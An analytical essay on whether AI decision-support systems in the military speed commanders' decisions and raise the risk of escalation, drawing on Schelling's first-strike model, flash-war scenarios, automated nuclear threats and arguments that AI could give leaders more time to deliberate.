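# AI-Assisted Decisions, Speed and the Risk of Military Escalation

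## Decision support, escalation and the meanings of speed

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to collect, sort and interpret information, and several governments have said they want it so that commanders can decide sooner. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted messages produce more material than any staff can read, and software now sorts much of it. Scholars disagree about how such software would affect a crisis between states. Some fear that leaders will use force before anyone has had time to find an alternative. Others think the same tools could give leaders more time, and better reasons to hold back. They disagree partly because "decision", "escalation" and above all "faster" each have several meanings.

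### What decision-support software does

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses information or suggests options while a person keeps the formal decision. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), divides the work into describing, predicting and recommending. Descriptive software filters reports and flags the relevant ones, predictive software might forecast where enemy troops will move, and software that recommends might nominate a target. A single product can do one of these jobs or all of them. Decision-support software predates modern AI, and earlier "expert systems" applied rules that programmers wrote by hand. Newer systems find statistical patterns in data, and some contain a language model, an AI system trained on text that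 can answer questions, reason in words and recommend actions.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed mostly American products and listed a wide range of proposed uses, including mapping friendly and enemy forces, spotting odd ship movements, pairing weapons with targets, generating courses of action and warning of preparations for war. Forecasting what an enemy will do is harder than mapping its positions, which a human can check against photographs. Probasco and colleagues compare the problem to weather forecasting, which is reliable only about a week ahead even though weather obeys well-understood physical laws.

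*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which analysts use such a system to plan a strike. They ask it for targets in their area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by local residents, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system matches aircraft to munitions. New intelligence then suggests that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options using only aircraft already overhead. The new option involves a bomb with a larger blast radius. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer must now weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians.

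A human could have stopped at any point in that story. But once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An error in such a weapon can kill directly, whereas an error in a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun describe targeting as a cycle of setting goals, finding targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used in the attack itself, while decision-support systems can shape almost all of the cycle, though Blanchard and Bruun see their use in setting goals as still mostly an aspiration.

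The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons is not sharp. The same American Patriot air-defence missile battery can serve as decision support in manual mode, where an operator decides whether to engage, or as an autonomous weapon in "auto-fire" mode, where it engages on its own. The boundary may also be moving. Bloomberg journalists read a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon had approved in April 2026 without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, their story as published by NDTV, reports that the doctrine's drafters envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For now the distinction matters legally in the United States. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that only recommends.

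A person who formally makes the decision may still exercise little judgment. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer who approves a strike on a school bus because the screen labels it a missile launcher shows this bias, as does a watch officer who ignores a telephoned warning because no alarm has sounded. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Both affect speed as well as accuracy. An officer with automation bias may sign off without weighing the options, even when there is time to do so, while one with a strong aversion will redo the machine's work by hand and use up whatever time it saved.

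Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, worry that deference to AI could replace a commander's judgement. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, expect language models to make this problem worse, because fluent text looks like the product of careful thought. This is a plausible prediction about leaders, not a measurement of their behaviour.

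### Which part gets faster

The decision cycle runs from detecting an event, through analysis and deliberation, to carrying out an order. American officers usually learn a similar scheme, the strategist John Boyd's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). Deliberation time, the part that matters most for the dispute, is the time people have to weigh options after information arrives and before they must act.

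"Faster" can mean shortening any of the four stages, and the consequences differ a good deal. An invented example with numbers may help. Suppose a government has 30 minutes between a hostile launch and the last moment at which a response could still take effect. Detection takes 5 minutes, analysis 12 and execution 5. That leaves

deliberation time = 30 − 5 − 12 − 5 = 8 minutes.

Now suppose software cuts analysis from 12 minutes to 2. The effect of the same software depends on how long the leaders then deliberate. If they use the whole window, they have 18 minutes to think instead of 8. If they think for 8 minutes as before, their response takes effect 10 minutes earlier with no loss of deliberation. If they treat the top-ranked option as the answer and approve it in a minute, the entire cycle lasts 13 minutes and includes almost no deliberation.

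Quicker detection, like quicker analysis, leaves more time for whoever acts next. Quicker execution also gives a government more time, because if it can carry out an order in one minute instead of five, it can wait four minutes longer before giving it. But its opponent then has less warning and a shorter window. If both sides acquire faster weapons and the 30 minutes shrink to 18, the government with the new software has 6 minutes to deliberate (18 − 5 − 2 − 5 = 6), fewer than it had before it bought anything. A government's deliberation time therefore depends on its rival's machines as well as its own.

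In practice the stages overlap. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* (2022) argues that a decision is the output of a process rather than a single moment. Whoever designs the ranking has already settled part of what the commander will consider. The essay *Untying the Ooda Loop*, from Homeland Security Newswire, goes further and describes a path on which armies first merge observing and orienting into one automated step of "recognition" and eventually move directly from prediction to action, leaving no separate stage of deliberation to shorten.

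### Choosing a target, widening a war, starting one

Public debate often treats three decisions as one: which target an officer should strike in a war already under way, whether a government or senior commander should widen that war, and whether a government at peace, or in a crisis short of war, should fight at all.

Most of what people know about military AI concerns software for choosing targets, such as the American system Maven and similar systems in other armies. Erskine and Miller complain that scholars and diplomats have concentrated on this software at the expense of what they call the "war-room", where leaders decide whether to resort to force. The United Nations Charter governs that decision, whereas international humanitarian law governs how armies fight. Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI could enter the war-room. A state might delegate a response to a machine, for example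 an automatic reply to a cyberattack, and so find itself at war without anyone having chosen it. Or leaders might make the decision themselves but consult decision-support systems. AI already contributes indirectly, through the intelligence that reaches leaders. Erskine and Miller concede that more direct use is still speculative, though they think it is imminent.

So evidence about one of these decisions is weak evidence about the others. If a trial showed that a tool helps a battalion find enemy trucks in half the time, that would give us little reason to think a cabinet with a similar tool would go to war sooner. The battalion is already fighting and presumably has standing permission to shoot at trucks, while a cabinet has to consider allies, voters, the opponent's pride and the option of doing nothing.

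The three decisions are connected, however. A strike that a targeting officer considers routine can widen a war if the other side values the target more than the officer knew.

### Kinds of escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, including the first use of force in a crisis. HCSS, a Dutch security think tank, distinguishes vertical escalation, in which violence intensifies, from horizontal escalation, in which the conflict spreads to other places, times or domains, such as from land into cyberspace.

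Escalation can also be classified by intention. A SIPRI (2025) paper on nuclear risk sets out the usual three categories, which apply to conventional war as well. Two imaginary neighbours, Arvia and Belan, are in dispute over a strait.

Deliberate escalation is escalation that a state intends. Suppose Arvia's government sinks a Belanese patrol ship because it has concluded a show of force will make Belan back down. The escalation is deliberate even if that conclusion is wrong.

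Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its opponent. For example, Arvia might bomb a coastal radar that it takes for ordinary air defence. If Belan relies on the same radar to warn it of missiles aimed at its capital, it might conclude that a much larger attack has begun and launch its own missiles, a response Arvia neither wanted nor expected.

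Accidental escalation comes from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. For example, an Arvian drone might cross the border because of a faulty map and fire on a barracks, or a Belanese battery commander might open fire against orders.

Decision-support systems complicate this scheme a little. If software mistakes a fishing fleet for an invasion force and Belan's president orders a strike on it, the president acted deliberately but on an error. The case is best classed as accidental because the mistake caused it, even though a human was in charge throughout. With more time, somebody may catch the false identification, or ask how Belan would interpret the loss of its radar. More time does less to prevent escalation that leaders want, unless they change their minds.

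Crisis stability is a condition in which neither of two states gains by striking first out of fear that the other is about to. Suppose Arvia and Belan each keep all their missiles at one open airfield. Whichever fires first destroys the other's whole force, so each has a reason to fire as soon as it suspects the other, and each knows this about its rival. This crisis is unstable even if both governments would prefer peace, because stability depends on the situation they are in rather than on what they intend. If both move their missiles to submarines, which are hard to find, waiting becomes much safer.

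Specialists on nuclear weapons use the term more narrowly. SIPRI (2026) defines it as the absence of incentives for nuclear attack. Sethi (2026) explains that any development that lets one side do harm without fear of retaliation can produce instability, and gives the example of a "splendid first strike", an attack so complete that the victim cannot hit back. Crisis stability may also affect how states choose to use AI. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident states are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed more probable.

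### Why armed forces want speed

Targets move, so an army that takes an hour to decide will often find that its target has gone. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that would search intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". In the announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promised to cut the time it takes "to identify a critical development and act" and to keep commanders in charge of every decision. Producing options within seconds speeds up analysis, but the time between identifying a development and acting on it also includes deliberation. Rivalry is another reason to want speed. Australian defence researchers quoted by Probasco and colleagues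 warned in 2020 that adversaries who embrace such technology would probably have a "dramatically reduced decision-making cycle".

Some official remarks about speed concern the adoption of AI rather than the use of force. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Secretary of War wrote that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Most of the memorandum deals with how quickly the department buys and installs AI. One requirement, for instance, is that new commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of public release. The phrase alone is not proof of haste in battle, since an army could adopt software quickly and still take as long as before to deliberate.

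### From faster analysis to the use of force

The fear that AI will bring force sooner rests on a chain of four claims:

1. AI speeds analysis.
2. Faster analysis speeds decisions.
3. Faster decisions leave less deliberation.
4. Less deliberation makes force more likely.

Writers often state the first and last claims in this chain and leave the middle implicit. Annett (2026) comes closer than most to stating the middle, writing in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that AI can accelerate commitment in ways that "compress opportunities for political intervention". Each claim could be false while the others are true, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

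Timed trials can show whether AI speeds analysis. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports on Air Force experiments in 2025 in which two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in one hour. An officer in charge of the work said the systems made recommendations at 16 times the usual speed. This is good evidence of fast output, but no commander could read some 300 solutions per problem, so the value of the speed depends on how well the solutions are ranked.

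Whether faster analysis speeds decisions depends on how people respond to it. Researchers can test this in experiments by varying how much information participants receive, or how soon, and recording when they decide. They can also check records of actual operations to see whether commanders with faster staffs give orders sooner. Commanders may well not, because they ask for another report or wait for the situation to become clearer.

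Faster decisions do not necessarily leave less time for deliberation. In the missile example, a decision can come ten minutes sooner because the analysts finished ten minutes sooner, while the leaders' own discussion lasts as long as ever. To measure the time available for deliberation, one needs the interval between the leaders receiving the information and giving the order. Historians can sometimes reconstruct this interval from meeting minutes and recordings, as they have for the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The pace of approvals in current wars gives a rougher indication.

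The claim that less deliberation makes force more likely is the hardest to test. Psychologists can isolate the effect of time by limiting how long people have to make a choice and seeing whether they become more aggressive, but the participants are not leaders deciding whether to go to war. Simulated crises are closer to the real decision, but no lives are at stake. Past crises involve real leaders and real stakes, but they have a serious confounding problem because leaders who have already decided to fight may deliberate less for that reason. A short discussion before a war therefore need not have caused it.

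Even if one of the four claims is false, AI might still raise the risk of war in another way. Software that could locate an opponent's hidden missiles would damage crisis stability without rushing anyone's decisions, and a false alarm can mislead even a leader with plenty of time to assess it.

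## The argument that faster decisions bring force sooner

Writers who expect AI to bring force into a crisis sooner describe several ways this could happen. Leaders may be rushed, they may have time but be afraid to use it, or they may have delegated the decision beforehand. The oldest explanation is the fear that the other side will strike first. Strategists analyzed this fear for nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and much of the later writing on AI and escalation borrows from their work.

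### The fear that the other side will strike first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could become "victims of the logic that governs their expectations of each other". Schelling (1980) illustrates the question with a burglar in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and either may fire in what he regards as self-defence.

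The obvious guess is that such fears feed on each other, so that a small suspicion grows into a large one. Schelling built a model to check this, and for two players who calculate, the guess turned out to be wrong. Suppose each side values continued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at h, suffering such an attack at −h, and a simultaneous attack at 0. As long as h is below 1, both prefer peace to anything else. Suppose also that there is a known probability P that the other side will attack anyway, through irrationality or by mistake. Attacking is then worth (1 − P)h on average, and waiting is worth (1 − P) − Ph. So waiting is better whenever

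P < 1 − h.

If h is 0.5, a calculating government waits whether P is 0.2 or 0.49, and mutual fear adds nothing to the original risk. If P rises to 0.51, the government attacks, and its opponent, which can make the same calculation, attacks too, so war is certain above the threshold.

The threshold depends on how much a surprise attack is worth and how likely it is to succeed. If a surprise attack is almost as good as peace, with h at 0.9, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent is enough for war. If surprise succeeds only with probability Q, the condition becomes P < 1 − Qh, and halving the chance of surprise in the original case raises the threshold from 50 to 75 per cent. Software that helps an attacker find its targets and hit them before they can move raises h or Q, so it can damage crisis stability even if it doesn't rush anyone's decisions. Software that gives earlier warning of an attack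 has the opposite effect, because it lowers the rival's chance of surprise. Schelling drew the odd but correct conclusion that a state can gain by paying for its enemy's warning system.

Schelling did find conditions under which fear spirals. One is nervousness. If the householder's hand shakes, the burglar becomes more frightened and his hand shakes too, so each becomes more likely to fire without having decided to. Another involves warning systems. A government that becomes more afraid of attack may tell its operators to act on weaker evidence. They will then miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms, and a false alarm may set off a "retaliation" against a state that has done nothing. That state is now in more danger and has reason to loosen its own standard of evidence. Both would be safer if both demanded more evidence, but neither can see the other's instructions. An alarm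 threshold set in software would be at least as hard to inspect.

Schelling's historical example was the mobilisation of 1914. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted by the blog Isegoria (2026), he points out that a country prepared for war by the same steps it would take to launch one. Its neighbours could not tell which it was doing, and railway timetables made it dangerous to stop mobilising halfway.

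James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, has done the most to apply this reasoning to AI. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) argues that crisis management at machine speed would leave leaders too little time to correct mistaken beliefs about an enemy, even if good information about its intentions arrived. He grants that, "prima facie", AI tools can improve awareness and give commanders more time to deliberate, but he thinks the faster pace of war removes that extra time. He calls the argument mostly deductive, like Schelling's.

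Leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, recalls that before the First World War many people believed railways and quick-firing artillery favoured the attacker. Trench warfare showed they were wrong, but the belief had already helped to hurry governments into war. Singer sees a similar belief about AI today. There is also some evidence that people with a first-strike advantage sometimes use it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. This is evidence about the temptation to use an advantage, which is Schelling's h and Q, but it is little evidence about haste.

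### An hour for each step

A simple example can quantify how faster analysis affects deliberation. Arvia and Belan, the two imaginary neighbours with a disputed strait, both detect an incident at noon. Each needs 60 minutes for analysis, 60 for deliberation and 60 for execution, so either could act at 3 p.m. Arvia then buys software that cuts its analysis to 10 minutes.

If Arvia's leaders still deliberate for an hour, Arvia can act at 2.10 p.m., 50 minutes earlier than before. Suppose Belan has no such software and must also act by 2.10. It needs an hour for analysis and an hour for execution, which leaves 130 − 60 − 60 = 10 minutes to deliberate. If Belan buys the same software, it has 130 − 10 − 60 = 60 minutes again. If Arvia keeps to its old deadline of 3 p.m., its leaders have 180 − 10 − 60 = 110 minutes, while Belan's still have an hour without the software.

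| Case | Both act by | Arvia deliberates | Belan deliberates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the software | 3.00 p.m. | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Only Arvia has it and acts early | 2.10 p.m. | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Both have it and act early | 2.10 p.m. | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Only Arvia has it and keeps the old deadline | 3.00 p.m. | 110 minutes | 60 minutes |

So faster analysis does not by itself shorten deliberation. Deliberation gets shorter in just one case, for the state that did not automate, and only because its rival chose to act early.

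A race to act first would change this. Suppose both states have the software and each believes that whoever strikes first will win. Belan's generals propose to act at 2 p.m., which leaves their leaders ten fewer minutes for discussion. Arvia expects this and plans to act at 1.50 p.m. If both keep moving their plans earlier, they end up acting at 1.10 p.m. with no deliberation. But the same race could have happened without the software, and it would have ended at 2 p.m., also with no deliberation. The reward for going first removes the leaders' hour of deliberation, while faster analysis only determines how early the race can end.

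The example also assumes that checking the machine's output does not use up the minutes saved. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt this for nuclear early warning. A system that has done very well in tests can still report a launch that never happened, and nobody can predict which report will be wrong. With stakes this high, every alarm needs checking, and checking is slow when the software's output comes without reasons that a person can follow. If Arvia's staff spend 50 minutes verifying what the machine produced in 10, its leaders have saved no time. How long checking takes depends on the system. Confirming a missile launch against a second, independent sensor might take a minute, whereas confirming a judgement about what an enemy intends might take days.

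### Flash wars

A flash war is one that automated systems on opposing sides start or widen by reacting to each other before people can step in. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, and the German researchers Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer have warned of this. In the scenario they describe, the shooting begins before leaders hear of it, so the danger does not depend on leaders making hurried decisions.

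The name comes from the stock market. In the "flash crash" of 2010, as Schwartz and Horowitz recount, automated trading systems caused the market to lose around a trillion dollars in value within minutes. This could happen without any firm wanting a crash, because a program that sells when prices fall pushes them down further, which triggers other programs to sell. Two air-defence networks could in principle escalate in a similar way. One side's radar switches to tracking mode, and the other side's software classifies this as preparation to fire and sends up drones. The first side's software, which had already flagged a possible threat, then treats the drones as confirmation.

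The analogy makes flash wars look too mild in two ways. The market recovered, whereas, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, nobody could fully repair the damage from even one nuclear weapon. A stock exchange can also suspend trading, but no authority has the power to halt two hostile states. On the other hand, trading programs already had permission to trade, and a trade takes effect almost immediately. Most weapons in peacetime need a human order, and ships and aircraft take hours to arrive. The analogy is therefore a poor fit for a cabinet's decision to go to war. It fits best where machines are allowed to act without human approval and the action is quick, as in cyber operations, missile defence and perhaps encounters between drones.

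The best-known detailed scenario of a flash war is a fictional one in Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025). In the scenario, set in 2030, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel. China's command software classifies the collision as a provocation and recommends surveillance drones and a missile-defence alert. Taiwan's software classifies these moves as aggression and automatically deploys coastal missile batteries. Each side's system then misclassifies routine manoeuvres as preparation for an attack, the human operators cannot keep up with the recommendations, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours.

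The early steps are believable, and they show how two cautious systems might provoke each other. The last step, a nuclear exchange, is much less believable. Forty-eight hours gives the two sides plenty of time to talk, and diplomacy fails only because Johnson has both of them ignore the diplomats. Taiwan also has no nuclear weapons, so an "exchange" requires another state to have joined in, and the scenario skips the decision that brought it in. Johnson defends such stories as a way to notice paths to war that ordinary analysis might miss. That seems right, but those paths may still be very unlikely.

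### Approving what the machine proposes

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras (2026) of the US Army War College explain step by step how a person who formally makes decisions might end up merely approving them. They compare the officer in an AI-enabled headquarters to the heroine of the American television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who takes a job wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt. When she falls behind, she starts hiding unwrapped chocolates in her hat, so the supervisor sees none and orders the belt to go faster.

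In Hill and Gerras's account, sensors and unmanned systems create the need for decisions faster than people can make them, and a backlog forms. Officers then improvise. They may bundle dozens of small recommendations into one approval, accept recommendations without the required checks, or change the system's settings without permission so it handles more cases by itself. Each of these clears the backlog but leaves what they call an "illusion of human control".

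Hill and Gerras think machines that make lethal decisions alone are probably inevitable, and that a machine built to weigh human risk might choose more humanely than an overwhelmed officer. They do not argue for slowing the process, but someone who accepts their description of the bottleneck could just as well conclude that armies should produce fewer recommendations.

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two sources of time pressure. Sometimes the situation itself leaves little time, as when a missile will land in under half an hour. In other cases, superiors create the pressure by expecting people to keep up with the machine and rewarding those who approve more. Amoroso and colleagues give the second explanation for reports from Gaza, in which Israeli personnel said they spent about 20 seconds on some targets. An officer in that position also has an incentive to follow the software, because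 his superiors will blame him personally if he overrides it and is wrong, but he can blame the software if he follows it and is wrong.

This mechanism is strong for targeting but weaker for the decision to start a war. Cabinets don't have quotas to meet, and a prime minister who wants another day to decide can usually take it. A milder version may still affect national leaders. Anisha Mohammed, in *Oxford Political Review*'s *Governing Acceleration*, suggests that when a system presents its recommendation as high-confidence and urgent, disagreement can look reckless and delay can look incompetent. People also tend to choose among the options in front of them. A leader who receives three ranked military responses may never ask about sending an envoy. That has more to do with which options are presented than with time pressure, and it could happen even when there is plenty of time to decide.

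### Moves that nobody can interpret

States in a crisis communicate partly through what their forces do. A government that moves a warship forward but keeps its aircraft on the ground may be signaling that it will defend its claim but would prefer not to fight. Johnson argues that conveying both resolve and restraint is already hard, and becomes harder when nonhuman agents take part in the decisions.

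Suppose an unmanned Belanese boat turns sharply towards an Arvian island. An admiral may have ordered the turn as a warning, or the boat's software may have been avoiding a fishing net. If Arvia mistakes the software's turn for a warning, it responds to a threat that Belan never made. It could equally dismiss a real warning as a software fault. Confusion about who chose a move can therefore lead a state to overreact or underreact, and the argument needs a further reason to expect overreaction.

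According to Johnson, leaders tend to see their adversaries as more centralised and disciplined than they are, so they will probably assume that somebody ordered the turn. He adds that a leader who already thinks the other side is hostile will read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. Confusion can also directly increase the fear of surprise attack, as the Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age* argues about the fog of war in general. Third parties might exploit this confusion. According to the Arms Control Association's review of Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb*, he also worries that terrorists or non-nuclear states could use AI to provoke a nuclear war between others.

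These are good reasons, but they leave out a possible benefit. If both sides know that a machine may have chosen a move, the side that made it can blame the machine, and the other side can accept that excuse without looking weak. Governments have long found it convenient to apologise for mechanical failures. Whether they would offer such excuses, and whether the other side would believe them, probably depends on whether they have time to talk before anyone responds.

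### Threats that carry themselves out

So far automation has taken decisions away from leaders by accident or under pressure, but leaders might also give decisions away deliberately to win a dispute. It is hard to credibly threaten nuclear war against a state that can retaliate, because everyone knows that carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel wins if the other driver can still steer.

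Schelling imagined a "little black box" with a roulette wheel inside. Its owner sets it running, tells the enemy that it has a small, known chance of starting a total war each day, and shows that nobody can stop it until the enemy complies. The owner never has to decide to start the war. Schelling added that a more automatic box may be less risky, since the enemy gains less by testing the owner's nerve and prolonging the danger.

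The closest historical precedent is the Soviet system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe how it would monitor for signs of a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not reach the leadership, pass launch authority to a lower-level officer. That officer would still decide whether to launch. The system was meant to guarantee retaliation, which arguably reduces haste, because leaders who trust the guarantee can wait until they are sure before launching. Schwartz and Horowitz worry about a different use, in which an aggressor automates its nuclear threats to keep what it has seized.

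Schwartz and Horowitz ran experiments in Britain to test how people respond to a threat of automated nuclear use. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin kept the decision himself, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, participants thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out the automated threat. Twenty per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. In a second experiment, with about 1,060 people and less dramatic wording, participants again found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on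 their willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

Schwartz and Horowitz then presented both versions to 117 members of the British parliament. The MPs gave nearly the same estimate of the chance of nuclear use in each case, 38.5 per cent for the ordinary threat and 39.1 per cent for the automated one. Yet support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or that an automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

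They later summarised the work more simply, writing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The MPs' answers support only the claim about backing down, and MPs are more like the people who would decide than the general public is. The effect on the MPs was also modest, and they were answering a questionnaire. Still, a government that was about to lose might be tempted to automate its threats for a small advantage. Johnson's counterargument is that giving way to a mechanism may damage a leader's reputation less than giving way to a rival's will. If so, automated threats could make retreat easier, as the state making them wants. The danger would come from a false alarm, or from two states that had both given up the ability to back down.

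### Forces that can wait

Schelling himself gave the best answer to the fear of a first strike, which is to have weapons that can survive one, such as missiles in submarines. If both sides have them, both can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait". Belan's leaders had ten minutes to deliberate only because they had to act by 2.10 p.m. With such missiles, they would not face that deadline and could establish what happened and respond the next day.

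A larger missile force can provide the same protection. Schelling supposed that a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack to deter one, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To leave fewer than 100, an attacker would need slightly more than 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. Schelling made the same case for forces that can survive in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article for an air force readership, as a protection against false alarms and mischief as well as deliberate attack.

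I think this seriously limits the argument for the large nuclear powers, though this objection also has limits.

Few states have missile submarines, and most weapons in a conventional war sit on airfields, in ports and in depots that an enemy can hit. Survivability can also decline. If AI made submarines or mobile launchers easier to find, h and Q would rise again and the deadline would return.

Historians and strategists have doubts about the starting point too. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that Schelling and others often held misguided views of surprise attack and arms racing. It also notes that he recommended both stability and coercion, which often conflict. The black box and the survivable submarine come from the same book. Schelling also allowed that some instability may do good. In the extracts that Isegoria reproduces,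 he wrote that a canoe can be safer than a rowing boat if it makes the passengers more careful. By that reasoning, leaders who feared a flash war might avoid the crises that could start one.

### Leaders who want to keep the decision

Singer makes the fullest case that governments will not hand nuclear decisions to machines. He argues that an enemy could try to fool the system by manipulating its inputs, and that there are no past nuclear wars from which it could learn. He also notes that an American defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch.

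Singer's main reason is political, and it is the most convincing, since laws change and technology improves. National leaders usually trust their own judgement. Singer argues that an elected leader would not let software choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on a nuclear strike, and that voters would punish one who proposed it. Autocrats are even less willing to share power. In China, the authority to launch rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He adds that armies want AI for finding small, moving targets, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly aimed at large ones that planners chose long ago.

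This is a strong objection to the black box and to a flash war that begins with nuclear weapons. It is weaker against flash wars that begin below the nuclear level, because a leader who would never delegate a nuclear launch might readily delegate missile defence or the reply to a cyberattack. It hardly answers the fear of a first strike, because that fear also affects leaders who keep every decision for themselves. Singer agrees on this last point and expects AI to make war between humans more likely, partly because manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which rely on AI-enabled guidance, could cut the time for a nuclear decision from roughly 15–30 minutes to less than ten. These weapons steer around sensors and defences, so they get much closer to the target before anyone detects them, although they do not fly much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles. Faster analysis could save some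 of the remaining minutes, but it cannot make up for a late warning.

### Which premises evidence can test

The threshold in Schelling's game and the arithmetic of the two rivals follow from their assumptions, so experiments can test only whether those assumptions hold. Besides running experiments on information and time pressure, researchers can measure how long officers spend on each recommendation and count the errors they catch. In an experiment like the British one, researchers could tell some participants that a person had ordered a hostile move and others that a program had, then compare their responses.

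It is harder to establish whether AI favours the side that strikes first, because that depends on secret capabilities. Leaders' beliefs about it may be easier to study, and would matter just as much in a crisis. Flash wars are the hardest to study. No state will reveal what its systems can do, so, as Singer warns, opposing military AIs will probably interact for the first time in a real confrontation.

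## The argument that AI can help leaders hold back

Other scholars and officials expect AI to make crises safer, for several reasons that need separate answers. Earlier detection and faster analysis could give leaders more time before a fixed deadline. Better checking could catch false alarms. An AI adviser could challenge leaders' assumptions, widen their options and show them how the crisis looks to their opponent. Finally, AI could slow decisions down, because people would have to question its output before relying on it. That questioning would take up some of the time gained from earlier detection and faster analysis.

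In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025), a security scholar at Stanford, says the dispute is over uses such as combining sensor data or suggesting courses of action. He places these between letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons, which nobody has seriously proposed, and using software to complete words in a staff officer's report, to which nobody objects.

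### Minutes before a deadline

Nuclear early warning is the usual example. In a January 2025 debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued for using AI in American nuclear command. Mineiro said software that recognised a launch and plotted its path sooner would "expand the decision space" for leaders who have half an hour at most. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) likewise argues that longer decision times could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. Horowitz adds that people in a hurry tend to rely on intuitive judgement, and that a few extra minutes would let them reason more carefully.

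It isn't clear how many minutes AI could save. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, notes that American satellites already detect a launch within seconds, and that the United States began building computers to sort warning data in the 1950s. He thinks AI might improve speed only slightly.

A more serious objection is that leaders who save time by using AI may act earlier instead of deliberating longer. In 2025, the general in charge of American nuclear forces told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", which promises faster decisions rather than more time for discussion. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) quotes the remark, along with the general's assurance that humans would keep the authority.

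Whether leaders get the minutes that AI saves probably depends on what their government gains by acting early. Once missiles are in the air, their flight time sets the deadline. A government that can still launch its own missiles safely at minute 20 gains almost nothing by launching at minute 12, so it has good reason to give its leaders the extra eight minutes. In a conventional clash where striking first is a large advantage, two rivals like Arvia and Belan would use those minutes to attack sooner. The argument that AI can help leaders hold back is therefore much stronger for nuclear warning than for most other military decisions.

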